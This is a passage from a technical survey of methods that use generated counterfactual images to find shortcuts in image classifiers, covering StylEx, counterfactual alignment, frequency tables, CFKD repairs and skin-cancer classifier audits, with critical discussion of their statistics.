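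Wrong labels might explain more of the fall in accuracy. Fifteen people checked 50 of the edited images and found that the original label was still plausible for 95% of them. In one failure, a typewriter became a stapler, but the label was still "space bar". If 5% of all the edited images had wrong labels, a classifier with 80% accuracy could lose about four points for that reason alone. The sample is too small to show how much of the fall wrong labels explain, but it would be worth checking every image whose prediction changed from right to wrong, along with a random sample of the others.

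The editor also made unrequested changes. When the caption changed from "woman" to "lifeguard", the person became muscular and appeared to change gender. The researchers checked all 781 edited images and removed eight more with similar problems.

To find weaknesses in particular classes, Prabhu and colleagues grouped similar edits and looked for the groups with the largest average change in confidence. The results suggested that ResNet-50, a common classifier, relied on the breed of the dogs to recognise a dog sled. It classified one photograph correctly until schnauzers replaced the huskies. But picking the largest of many effects tends to exaggerate its size, particularly if each group contains only a few edits. A fair estimate would require testing the same change of breed in new photographs of dog sleds.

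## StylEx: finding attributes by search and measuring their average effect

A person or a language model has to name attributes such as make-up, pacemakers or the breed of a sled dog before anyone can audit them. StylEx, which Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Explaining in Style*, starts with unnamed edits instead. It tries many edits on many images, averages how far each one moves the classifier's score, and keeps those with the largest average effects. It therefore selects edits by the classifier's response, as a search for flips does, but also measures each edit's average effect over many images, as an audit does. People then work out what the edits show.

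### Training a generator for one classifier

StylEx makes its edits with StyleGAN2, the GAN that Balakrishnan and colleagues used for their matched faces. StyleGAN2 builds a picture in layers, and in each layer a list of numbers sets how strongly various visual features appear. StylEx changes one of these numbers, called a style coordinate, and keeps the others fixed. Earlier research had found that a single coordinate often controls a single visible attribute.

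An ordinary StyleGAN2 may have no coordinate for the feature a classifier relies on, because it is trained to produce realistic pictures. A retina can look realistic without the small deposits that are a sign of diabetic macular oedema, a swelling that threatens sight. A GAN trained on retinal photographs without the classifier produced only healthy-looking retinas, so no edit made with it could reveal that the classifier uses the deposits.

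StylEx therefore trains a generator $G$ for one particular classifier $C$. An encoder $E$ turns a photograph $x$ into a code, and the generator receives that code together with the classifier's output, $C(x)$. It computes its style coordinates from both and tries to reproduce the photograph as $x' = G(E(x), C(x))$. Training minimises the sum of four terms:

$$L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{reg}} + L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{cls}}.$$

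The first is the usual GAN loss, which rewards realism, and the second is a standard StyleGAN2 term that keeps the latent space smooth. The third penalises differences between the photograph and its reconstruction. The last compares the classifier's probabilities for the two images:

$$L_{\text{cls}} = \sum_y C_y(x') \log \frac{C_y(x')}{C_y(x)}.$$

Suppose a deposit covers 10 by 10 pixels of a 256-by-256 image, or 0.15% of it. A generator that leaves out the deposit adds very little to the pixel differences. But if the omission lowers the disease probability from 0.9 to 0.5, $L_{\text{cls}}$ rises from 0 to 0.51.

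A generator might also reduce this term by adding an invisible pattern, as in an adversarial example. The other terms discourage this but don't rule it out, so a visible change in the edited image may not be what moved the score.

*Explaining in Style* contrasts the method with earlier GAN explanations, such as *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, which change all the relevant attributes at once.

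### How AttFind chooses

AttFind, the algorithm that picks the coordinates, starts with a set of images that the classifier does not assign to a target class $y$.

1. For every image $x$ and every coordinate not yet chosen, move the coordinate up by a fixed amount, then down, and generate the edited image $\tilde x$ each time.
2. Record the change in the score for the target class, $\Delta = C_y(\tilde x) - C_y(x)$. The score here is the unlimited number, not the probability.
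3. Average $\Delta$ over the images, separately for each coordinate and direction.
4. Discard any coordinate that raises the average score in both directions.
5. Choose the coordinate and direction with the largest average.
6. Remove the images whose score this edit raised by more than a threshold, because it already "explains" them.
7. Repeat until there are $M$ coordinates or no images left.

(The printed pseudo-code has "or" where it needs "and", so it would continue until both conditions held.)

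In a made-up example, an age classifier labels four faces as young. The target class is "old", the threshold is 1 and $M = 2$. The table gives the change in score for the better direction of each coordinate.

| | Face A | Face B | Face C | Face D | Average, all four | Average, C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Coordinate 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
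| Coordinate 3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

AttFind first chooses coordinate 1, which explains faces A and B. Once those faces are removed, coordinate 3 has the largest average effect, so AttFind chooses it and stops. Coordinate 2 is left out, even though its average effect over all four faces is nearly the largest. This is reasonable if the aim is a short list that covers many images, since coordinate 2 works on the same faces as coordinate 1. But someone who reads the list as a ranking of what the classifier relies on will miss coordinate 2.

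Step 4 is meant to remove edits that push the image so far from normal that the classifier's output becomes unreliable, but it can also remove attributes the classifier really depends on. For example, if a classifier treated both very dark and very pale X-rays as abnormal, AttFind would discard the coordinate for brightness.

A footnote in the paper describes the measured effect as an estimate of the average causal effect. This is fair for a coordinate inside the generator, because the algorithm changes that coordinate, holds the others fixed and measures the result. It is also the effect of glasses only if the coordinate changes glasses and nothing else. The average also depends on which faces are included. The algorithm selected coordinate 3 for its average of 0.9 over the two faces that coordinate 1 had failed to explain, but coordinate 3's average over all four faces is 0.5.

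### Why the winner looks too strong

Suppose coordinates 1 and 2 have the same average effect, 0.95, across all the faces the classifier calls young. In this sample of four, coordinate 1 happened to average 1.0 and coordinate 2 averaged 0.9, so AttFind chose coordinate 1. In another sample, coordinate 2 might have averaged higher and been chosen instead. Because AttFind chooses the coordinate with the largest measured effect, that measurement tends to be higher than the coordinate's effect on new images. A flip found by search is poor evidence of how often the edit works for much the same reason.

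The error shrinks as the number of images grows. If the changes in score have a standard deviation of 1 from image to image, an average over $n$ images has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Among 4,000 coordinates with no effect and independent errors, the largest average will typically be about 3.6 standard errors above zero, which is 0.11 with 1,000 images, 0.23 with 250 and 1.1 with ten.

AttFind probably doesn't overestimate the first coordinate's effect by much when it starts with a large set of images, especially if that effect is much larger than the rest. Its estimates for later coordinates are less reliable because it removes images in every round and may have only a few left. An easy remedy is to choose the coordinates on half the images and measure their effects on the other half.

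*Explaining in Style* doesn't describe such a split. It tests the chosen attributes on 1,000 random images but doesn't say whether AttFind had already used those images. The test changes up to ten of the top attributes and counts the images whose prediction flips, so it doesn't measure each attribute's own effect.

| Classifier | Chosen by correlation, ordinary GAN | Chosen by AttFind, ordinary GAN | Chosen by AttFind, StylEx's GAN |
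|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Sick and healthy leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats and dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Age of a face | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Gender of a face | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |

The first column uses an older rule, which picks the coordinates whose values differ most between the two classes. On faces, changing coordinates and measuring the effect works far better than relying on that correlation, and the gap is much too large for overestimation to explain. Training the generator with the classifier adds almost nothing on faces but helps a great deal on leaves and retinas, where the classes differ in small details.

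The flip rates are closer to a search's success rate than to an audit's result, because ten weak edits can add up to a flip even if none of them flips the prediction alone. In one of the paper's examples, three changes to a leaf each moved the probability slightly and together changed the prediction. The 93.9% flip rate for age therefore doesn't show how many predictions glasses alone would flip. In Bjøru and colleagues' audit of another age classifier, glasses flipped almost no predictions.

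### What people saw in the edits

StylEx produces an unlabeled animation of a changing picture. To test whether people can make sense of the attributes, the researchers ran two studies with participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

In one study, participants watched two animations of the same attribute on different images, then chose which of two further animations showed that attribute again. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants were right 98% of the time for the age classifier, 96% for gender, 93% for cats and dogs, and 92% for leaves. For attributes chosen by the older correlation rule, the figures ranged from 65% to 91%.

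In the other study, participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. Everyone used "glasses" for the top attribute of the age classifier, and for all but one of StylEx's attributes, all the descriptions had a word in common.

These results show that the attributes are recognisable and distinct, but not that each edit changes only one thing. A coordinate that added lipstick and also lengthened the hair would still pass the matching test. In the naming test, a participant asked for the most prominent change would write "lipstick" and leave the hair out. A better test would ask people to list every change they noticed, or to rate a list of attributes before and after the edit, as Balakrishnan and colleagues did with face images.

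Lang and Mosseri (2022) explain in *Introducing StylEx* that the program automatically selects the images that best demonstrate each attribute. This makes the attribute easier to name, but the probability changes printed on those images are likely to be larger than usual.

### Two attempts to reproduce it

The original team released a trained model only for the age classifier, and no training code. Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, rebuilt the system in different software, loaded the released model into it and ran AttFind on 250 faces. They got the same top four attributes, which they call skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses, and dark or white hair. This is a good check of AttFind, but it doesn't show whether a newly trained generator would lead to the same four attributes, because the replication reused the original one.

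Training their own version on handwritten digits was unstable, and the reconstruction error sometimes stopped falling. One run that converged used a classifier that labeled every digit an 8, so there were in effect no classifier decisions to explain. They could not test whether training with the classifier improves the attributes. The original training took about a week on eight GPUs, and each new classifier needs its own generator.

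They also repeated both user studies, with 30 people in each. Participants matched 98% of the attributes correctly for age and 94% for gender, close to the original results. Their descriptions varied more for an attribute that van de Geijn and colleagues call skin colour. The most common words were "bright" (37% of participants), "skin" (30%) and "light" (27%). The animation alone may not show whether the edit lightens people's skin or brightens the lighting. The difference matters because a large effect on the classifier is a fairness problem in the first case and a photography problem, with a different remedy, in the second.

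Van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues (2022), in a separate paper with the same title, trained new models on three datasets at lower resolution. Their results, including a study with 54 people, supported the original claims, although people could identify the attributes only "to a certain degree". Their images were too poor to compare directly with the original figures. They also found that images became less realistic as they changed more attributes at once. The flip rates in the table should therefore be read with caution, because some flips required changing several attributes, and a classifier may respond to the loss of realism as well as to the attributes.

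### Eyeliner, collarbones and an expert panel

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) at Google applied StylEx to eight medical classifiers. Three used photographs of the outside of the eye, three used photographs of the retina, and two used chest X-rays. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists then discussed what the attributes might mean.

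The researchers used a different selection rule from AttFind's. They moved each coordinate by four standard deviations in both directions, on 1,000 images, and counted how often the classifier's output changed by more than 0.15. They kept coordinates that did this in roughly 10% of the images from both classes, or 20% from one, and adjusted the cut-off by hand for each classifier. Four standard deviations is a very large step, since only about one image in 30,000 lies that far above the average if a coordinate's values follow a normal distribution. An effect at that distance shows that the classifier can respond to the attribute, but it is weak evidence about how much ordinary variation in it affects the output.

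Forty-two attributes passed, and the panel examined 15 of them in detail. One expert in each field had chosen these because they were clear, not redundant and physiologically plausible. This saves time but favours familiar signs of disease over strange ones, and a shortcut may well look strange. Some attributes were visible, but the experts could not interpret them.

Many of the 15 attributes were familiar: spoke-shaped opacities raised the cataract score, and an enlarged left side of the heart raised the score for an abnormal X-ray. Others were harder to explain. A thicker corneal arcus, a pale ring around the edge of the cornea, lowered the predicted probability of poorly controlled blood sugar. The doctors had expected the opposite, because the ring is more common in older people and blood sugar tends to rise with age. But the photographs came from a screening programme that referred its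 sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remained may have been unusually healthy.

A classifier that predicted patients' recorded race from X-rays was less likely to predict "Black" when the collarbones sat higher. Collarbones look higher in X-rays taken from the front, which are usually taken at the bedside. Because Black patients are admitted to hospital more often, the panel had expected higher collarbones to make a prediction of "Black" more likely. In this dataset, however, 68.9% of Black patients' images were taken from the front, compared with 75.9% of white patients' images.

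That difference fits the direction of the effect, but it can't explain much of the classifier's success. Guessing whether a patient is Black or white from the direction of the X-ray alone would give an AUROC of about 0.54, while the classifier's was 0.96.

Even describing a change can be difficult. The paper's abstract links predictions of abnormality to underexposed X-rays, but its detailed results link them to darker, overexposed X-rays. The panel suspected that bedside X-rays were again responsible, since they vary more in exposure and show sicker patients. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2025), a later method built on diffusion models, uses GPT-4 to supply attributes in words. This makes naming easier, but someone still has to check that each edit matches its name.

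The researchers write that their method was "not designed to assess causality", and Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in a summary of the study, describe its purpose as generating hypotheses. This doesn't contradict the footnote about average causal effects, because StylEx can estimate how changing an image affects a classifier's output without showing why the attribute is associated with the disease, or whether it would be in another hospital.

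Both questions arise with the most surprising attribute, eyeliner thickness, which came from a classifier for low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia. Thicker eyeliner raised the network's predicted probability both of low haemoglobin and of the patient being female. Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier had learned to use make-up as a clue to sex. They recommended further tests, such as analysing men and women separately. Researchers could also test the effect of eyeliner without a generator by photographing the same people with and without it on the same day, when their haemoglobin would be practically the same, and comparing the predictions.

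## Pooling many flips and checking them against planted shortcuts

AttFind averages each edit's effect over many images before it selects any. With an ordinary search, people can pool the results afterwards by running it on hundreds of photographs and seeing which changes recur. A change that appears on 300 of 400 faces may still come from a bias in the generator, even though it is not an accident of one photograph. In the mouth-and-hair example, the generator that moved hair ten times as easily as mouths would lengthen the hair on every face it edited. Pooling a thousand such pictures would not make the result more accurate, but would probably make it more convincing. Researchers therefore test pooled searches on classifiers with planted shortcuts, where they know what the searches should find.

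### Scoring one classifier's edits with another

Looking through hundreds of edited faces is slow. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, let other classifiers do the looking. An encoder turns a photograph into a code $z_0$, and a decoder $D$ turns codes back into images. To lower the score of a base classifier $f_b$, such as one for smiling, the search moves the code against the gradient:

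$$z_\lambda = z_0 - \lambda\,\frac{\partial f_b(D(z_0))}{\partial z}.$$

It raises $\lambda$ until the score has fallen by 0.6 or starts to go up again. A second classifier $f_1$, perhaps one for high cheekbones, then scores the decoded image before the edit, $x$, and after it, $x'$. The result is the second classifier's change divided by the first's:

$$\text{relative change} = \frac{f_1(x') - f_1(x)}{f_b(x') - f_b(x)}.$$

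If the smile score falls by 0.6 and the cheekbone score by 0.54, the ratio is 0.9. A ratio of 0 means the cheekbone score did not change, and a negative ratio means it rose.

Cohen and colleagues averaged this ratio over 400 images per class for pairs of CelebA attribute classifiers. Many results were unsurprising; for example, edits that removed a smile also lowered the scores for an open mouth and high cheekbones. The link between pointy noses and arched eyebrows was harder to explain, and the researchers suspect a shortcut.

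For some pairs, the ratio does not match the correlation in the labels. "Male" and "big nose" often go together in CelebA's labels and in the classifiers' predictions, but they hardly moved together under the edits. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the classifier does not exploit this correlation. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" had a high ratio despite a weak correlation in the labels.

The ratio also depends on which classifier guides the edit. On a separate set of held-out faces, edits that lowered the "male" score moved the "big nose" score 0.24 times as far, while edits that lowered "big nose" left "male" unchanged (0.00). The zero may result from "male" scores that were already close to 0 or 1, rather than from the cause the paper gives. Such scores barely move, as with make-up on faces that were already clearly smiling, so a classifier that produces them will seem unaffected by almost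 any edit. This fits the "male" classifier, whose ratio was 0.01 or less under nine of the twelve other classifiers' edits, including those that removed heavy make-up.

### The planted eyebrows

To check the method, Cohen and colleagues built a smile classifier with a known flaw by adding two scores together:

$$f_{\text{biased}}(x) = f_{\text{smiling}}(x) + 0.3\, f_{\text{arched eyebrows}}(x).$$

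In an example with one face, the eyebrows stayed the same when the ordinary smile classifier guided the edit, and the eyebrow ratio was 0.01. Using the biased classifier instead visibly changed the eyebrows and gave a ratio of 0.97.

The method found the planted flaw. The value 0.97 means that the eyebrow score fell almost as far as the combined score; it does not estimate the planted weight. Eyebrows have a weight of 0.3 in the sum, so they supplied 0.3 × 0.97, or 29%, of the combined score's fall. This calculation is impossible for a real classifier, whose weight is unknown.

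A search on raw pixels, using Wachter and colleagues' objective, missed the eyebrows. It lowered the smile score by adding small swirls to the face, and the eyebrow score stayed the same.

This is a rather easy test, because the classifier that detects the eyebrow change is also part of the biased score. A real smile classifier that had learned to use eyebrows would recognise them in its own way, so a separate eyebrow classifier might not respond to the same edits.

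### What else can raise the ratio

Suppose that edits made to flip an ordinary smile classifier also lower an eyebrow classifier's score on most faces. The smile classifier may rely on eyebrows, or the generator may flatten the eyebrows whenever it closes a mouth. The eyebrow classifier may also respond to smiles, in which case its score could fall even if the eyebrows didn't move.

In the worked example, the generator strongly affects the ratio of hair growth to the rise in smile score. Suppose a second classifier measures hair length perfectly. In the first search, the smile score rose by 0.2 and the hair grew by 0.006, a ratio of 0.03. With the generator that changes hair easily, the hair grew by 0.244 for the same rise in score, a ratio of 1.2, although the smile classifier was the same. This ratio differs from the classifier's reliance on hair, which is how much the smile score changes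 when someone changes the hair.

Cohen and colleagues use farm animals to show how a second classifier can mislead. Suppose a cow classifier gives low scores to anything on a beach, so the search replaces a farm with a beach. If a chicken classifier has learned the same shortcut, its score falls too, and the two seem to share animal features when they share only the beach shortcut. The opposite error can also occur, since a "beach" classifier that actually detects the absence of cows would not respond to the new background. They suggest using several second classifiers trained on different datasets. Their own face classifiers, however, differ only in the weights of the last layer, so they share nearly everything they have learned about faces, probably including some shortcuts.

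Comparing ratios between classifiers is safer than interpreting a single ratio, as long as the generator and the second classifier stay the same. Cohen and colleagues compared three classifiers on Waterbirds, a dataset in which researchers pasted birds onto backgrounds so that water birds mostly appear over water. One was an ordinary classifier, and the other two used training methods that were supposed to reduce reliance on backgrounds. Group DRO concentrates on the groups of images with the largest errors, and JTT gives extra weight to images that an earlier round of training got wrong. The average ratio with a water-background classifier was 0.35 for the ordinary classifier, 0.25 with Group DRO and 0.42 with JTT. On images chosen so that the background was misleading, their AUROCs were 0.69, 0.92 and 0.65, so ranking the three by ratio gave the correct order. But the Group DRO classifier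 still had a ratio of 0.25, and we can't tell how much of that comes from the generator without a classifier known to ignore backgrounds.

The ratio can also serve as a target when repairing a classifier. Cohen and colleagues adjusted twelve classifiers to bring their ratios with "big nose" towards zero, and succeeded for ten. But the "pointy nose" classifier's ratio with high cheekbones rose from 0.28 to 0.69. Like the blond-hair classifier that Jung and colleagues retrained, it may have replaced one cue with another.

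### From a count of flips to a flip rate

A gradient search records what changed when a prediction flipped, but not how often the same change would fail to flip one. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, also record the failures. A segmentation model divides each image into named regions, such as "rock" or "tree". Their program blurs, recolours or repaints one region at a time and checks whether the prediction flips. A Counterfactual Frequency table then adds up the flips for each region name.

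Such a count needs a denominator. Let $k$ be the number of flips from editing regions called "rock", $K$ the number of flips from all regions, $N$ the number of images and $n$ the number of "rock" regions edited. The published tables variously report

$$\frac{k}{K}, \qquad \frac{k}{N} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{k}{n},$$

and only $k/n$ is a flip rate.

The table gives $k/K$ for photographs of climbing. Rock regions caused 46.2% of all flips, compared with 11.7% for trees. The classifier seems to have learned backgrounds, since its accuracy fell from 99.4% on the training images to 21.4% on test images with different surroundings. But all the climbers in the training set were on rock walls, so rocks could have ranked first even if blurring them rarely flipped the prediction.

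The choice of denominator matters most for rare shortcuts. Hinns and Martens trained a classifier to tell horses from zebras after adding a watermark to 10% of the horse photographs, or 5% of the whole set. Removing watermarks flipped the prediction for 1.2% of all images, which ranked them last of the seven regions listed, behind regions such as trees (5.3%), grass (4.6%) and sky. When flips were instead divided by the number of times each region was detected, watermarks ranked first at 24.5% and trees fell to fifth at 16.3%. The two watermark figures are consistent, because 1.2% divided by 24.5% is 4.9%, close to the 5% of images that had a watermark.

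Even then the planted shortcut hardly stands out. Banners had a flip rate of 23.8%, and the table includes anything that appeared in at least 20 images. If there were only 21 banners, five flips would give 23.8%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 45%. The program also repainted watermarks but blurred most other regions, so each kind of edit would need its own control.

Because the program tries every region it can label, whether or not the prediction flips, this is an audit with an automatically generated list. The list has gaps, such as watermarks, which the general segmentation model has no label for. Hinns and Martens used a second model to search for them specifically, but someone who did not suspect watermarks would have missed them.

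Repainting introduces its own errors. Replacing water with grass in pictures of rowing boats flipped the prediction about 70% of the time, but in one picture the generator also altered the rowers' faces and wrote text on the grass.

### Marking each flip as true or false

The best evidence that pooled searches reveal real reliance comes from using them to repair classifiers. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, call their method counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to other signals.)

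One of their tests again uses portraits with a copyright tag, which is usually bold if the person is smiling and faint if not. CFKD then works as follows:

1. For each training image, a search looks for an edit that flips the prediction, say from "not smiling" to "smiling".
2. A teacher looks at the edited image. If the person is now smiling, the flip is true. If only the tag has become bolder, it is false.
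3. The false flips join the training data with their original label, here "not smiling".
4. The classifier trains again on the larger set.

The false flips supply the combination that was rare before, an unsmiling face with a bold tag. The teacher only has to recognise a smile, and does not need to notice the tag or know that it is a shortcut.

Bender and colleagues used 1,000 images from each of four datasets, in which the shortcut agreed with the class 98% of the time. The four were the tagged portraits, synthetic squares that should be classified by their own brightness and not the background's, blond hair with sex as the shortcut, and microscope images of breast-cancer tissue from two hospitals (Camelyon17) with the hospital's staining colour as the shortcut. The fifth dataset, 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, has a natural shortcut. The classifier should judge the follicles' stage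 of growth by their layers of cells but can do fairly well from their size.

They measured accuracy separately for each combination of class and shortcut, then averaged the four accuracies. CFKD raised this average from 51.1% to 94.5% on squares, from 51.3% to 79.6% on smiles, from 72.7% to 79.1% on blond hair, from 55.3% to 78.7% on cancer tissue, and from 65.9% to 83.9% on follicles.

Two controls suggest that the judged flips caused the improvement. Random variations from the same diffusion model, made without a search, raised the average by 3.8 points on squares and 11.8 on smiles, but did not raise it on the other three datasets. When a teacher marked flips at random, the squares classifier fell to chance accuracy.

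The teacher was usually another classifier, trained on data without the shortcut. Anyone who had such a classifier could use it instead. It stands in for a human expert, but Bender and colleagues tested a human teacher only on the squares, where the task is easy. The teacher may also transfer knowledge unrelated to the planted shortcut, since CFKD improved classifiers even when the training data did not contain a shortcut.

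The results depend heavily on the search method. The figures above come from SCE, the group's own method. With DiME, average accuracy stayed at 51.1% on squares and fell to 48.4% on cancer tissue. ACE worked almost as well as SCE on smiles (79.4%) but did not improve accuracy on the other two datasets tested. So if a pooled search finds no false flips, the classifier may still have a shortcut that this search cannot find.

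### Accuracy in the worst group

Average accuracy can be high even when a classifier still does poorly on one group. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, therefore also report accuracy on the worst of the four groups. They compare CFKD with four other repairs. DFR retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of examples from each group, while Group DRO, in this study, retrains the whole network. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC look for a direction inside the network that represents the shortcut. P-ClArC removes that direction, while RR-ClArC trains the network not to respond to it.

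In the symmetric datasets, 98% of each class has its usual version of the shortcut. In the asymmetric ones, only one class is skewed this way. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) on test images.

| Dataset | Before repair | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
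| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Cancer tissue, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Cancer tissue, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
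| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |

CFKD has the best average accuracy in six of the nine rows but the best worst-group accuracy in only four. On the symmetric smile data, the repaired classifier is right about half the time in its worst group, no better than guessing. On the asymmetric cancer data, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy. Some gaps are too small to matter. The rarest group in the blond-hair test has 165 people, so the difference between 52.1% and 55.8% is six people.

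Despite its title, the study is not an independent check of CFKD. Both researchers also worked on the 2025 paper, and CFKD's average accuracies on the four symmetric datasets and the follicles are identical in the two papers. The test conditions also put some competing methods at a disadvantage. In every dataset except the follicles, a rare group had eight training images and two validation images, which makes it very hard to choose good settings. DFR had to retrain on images that the network had usually already learned perfectly, although its inventors recommend new ones.

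Delzer and Bender gave the rival methods a large advantage by supplying labels for which images contained the shortcut. In practice, someone has to find that out. To do so, they tried SpRAy, which makes a heat map of the important pixels in each image and groups similar maps. It worked well on squares, but on the smile data it put 30 unsmiling faces in the bold-tag group, and only 20% of them belonged there. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy on the symmetric smile data fell from 32.6% to 12.6%, while CFKD, which needs no such labels, stayed at 51.2%.

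For blond hair, SpRAy found no usable groups by sex and often grouped the portraits by background colour instead. Delzer and Bender suspect that background colour happened to correlate with blond hair in their small sample. If so, SpRAy may have found a real shortcut but scored badly because only the planted one counted as correct.

### When nobody knows what to look for

Explanations are most useful if they can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects, but the best-known results on whether they can are discouraging. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested three kinds of explanation: heat maps from four gradient methods; TCAV, which measures sensitivity to a named concept; and influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction. They did not test counterfactual images.

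They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. Planting a shortcut in the data does not guarantee that the network learns it, so they measured how often adding the signal $c$ changed a prediction to the class $j$ that it went with in training:

$$P\bigl(\hat y_{\text{with } c} = j \mid \hat y_{\text{without } c} \neq j\bigr).$$

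This is a one-way flip rate, the same quantity that an attribute-effect audit measures. Networks with a rate above 0.85 counted as relying on the signal, and those with rates below 0.1 for every signal and class counted as normal.

The heat maps were much worse at telling the two apart. On dog photographs with the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. For the simplest gradient method, the similarity was 0.71 when the network relied on the tag and 0.76 when it did not. A heat map can't highlight the tag in photographs that don't contain it. A counterfactual search could have an advantage there, because it can add the tag if its generator is able to draw one.

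They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. People who had not been warned about shortcuts gave a classifier with a shortcut a median rating of 4 when they saw only its predictions and 3 when they also saw an explanation, whichever type it was, so the explanations made them warier but did not lead them to reject it. Among people who had been warned, only those using TCAV rejected the classifier, with a median rating of 2.

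Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that the explanations contain more information than people can see. They trained 100 networks with a planted shortcut and 100 without, then trained a program to tell from one explanation which sort of network had produced it. With a small square as the shortcut, the program was right 80% of the time from heat maps and 89% from influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. But the program had learned from 70 networks with that same square, and an engineer facing an unknown shortcut has no such examples.

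In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested counterfactual images. They had noticed in pilot studies that participants would approve a classifier for use even when they knew it was biased, which casts some doubt on recommendations as a measure. The researchers instead asked participants which attributes the classifier used.

Sixt and colleagues' classifier distinguished two imaginary animals made of blocks by the position of their legs, with the animals' colour and the shape of the blocks as planted shortcuts. Because a program drew the animals, the researchers could change one attribute at a time. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of predictions, colour 7.1% and block shape 3.9%. Bending the animal's body, which had nothing to do with the class, flipped 3.6%, almost as many as block shape. The direction of the score changes distinguished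 the two, since a linear relationship with block shape explained 31% of the variation in those changes and one with bending explained none. An auditor who reported only flip rates could have mistaken bending for a weak shortcut or missed the block shape.

In the main study, 240 people each saw one of three displays. The first showed counterfactual images from a network that can run backwards, so the classifier's own features produced the edited images without a separate generator. The second showed concepts that a program had extracted from the network, and the third showed 50 ordinary images sorted by the classifier's score. The counterfactuals helped people judge some attributes more accurately, but overall people did about as well with the sorted images and worse with the concepts.

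## Skin-cancer classifiers: from searched images to a controlled colour test

Sixt and colleagues could measure the effect of each attribute because a program drew their animals and could change one attribute at a time. This is rarely possible with photographs of skin, but a program can change their colour precisely. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, searched for edits that changed the predictions of five skin-cancer classifiers, and two dermatologists recorded what the edits had altered. The edits often made the skin pinker, so the researchers checked the effect of colour by tinting 20,260 images and running the classifiers again. The images from the search correctly indicated the direction of the tint's effect but were a poor guide to its size.

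### The five classifiers

The five classifiers had to tell melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless growths that look like it, such as moles. The researchers extracted two of them, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD), from the installation files of publicly available phone apps. DeepDerm is a copy of a famous academic classifier, trained on the same images as the original. ModelDerm is also academic, and a later version is approved for use in Europe. SIIM-ISIC imitates the winner of a 2020 competition but uses three networks instead of 90.

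DeGrave and colleagues ran the search on 20,260 dermoscopic images and 889 clinical images. The dermoscopic images were taken through a magnifying instrument that also shows the skin's deeper layers. The clinical images are ordinary photographs from online dermatology atlases.

The researchers also measured accuracy on a third collection, 282 photographs that became public only after they had obtained the classifiers. None of the five classifiers did well on it. The collection includes more dark skin and more rare conditions than the others, and its lesions were probably hard cases, since doctors had decided to biopsy them. Accuracy alone can't show which of these differences caused the poor results.

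### A generator that ignores the red dot

The search method comes from *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019). Like StylEx, it trains a GAN for one classifier. The generator $G$ takes an image and a target score, and learns to produce a version of the image that the classifier gives that score. Raising the target in steps produces a series of images that crosses the decision boundary.

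DeGrave and colleagues divide the classifier's scores into ten bands. Let $c$ be the band they ask for and $c_0$ the band that the image $x$ is already in. Training the generator minimises

$$L_{\text{GAN}} + 3\,L_{\text{rec}} + L_f.$$

The first term rewards realism, and $L_f$ penalises any gap between the requested score and the score that the edited image actually gets. The middle term keeps the edit close to the original:

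$$L_{\text{rec}} = \lVert x - G(x, c_0) \rVert_1 + \lVert x - G(G(x,c),\, c_0) \rVert_1.$$

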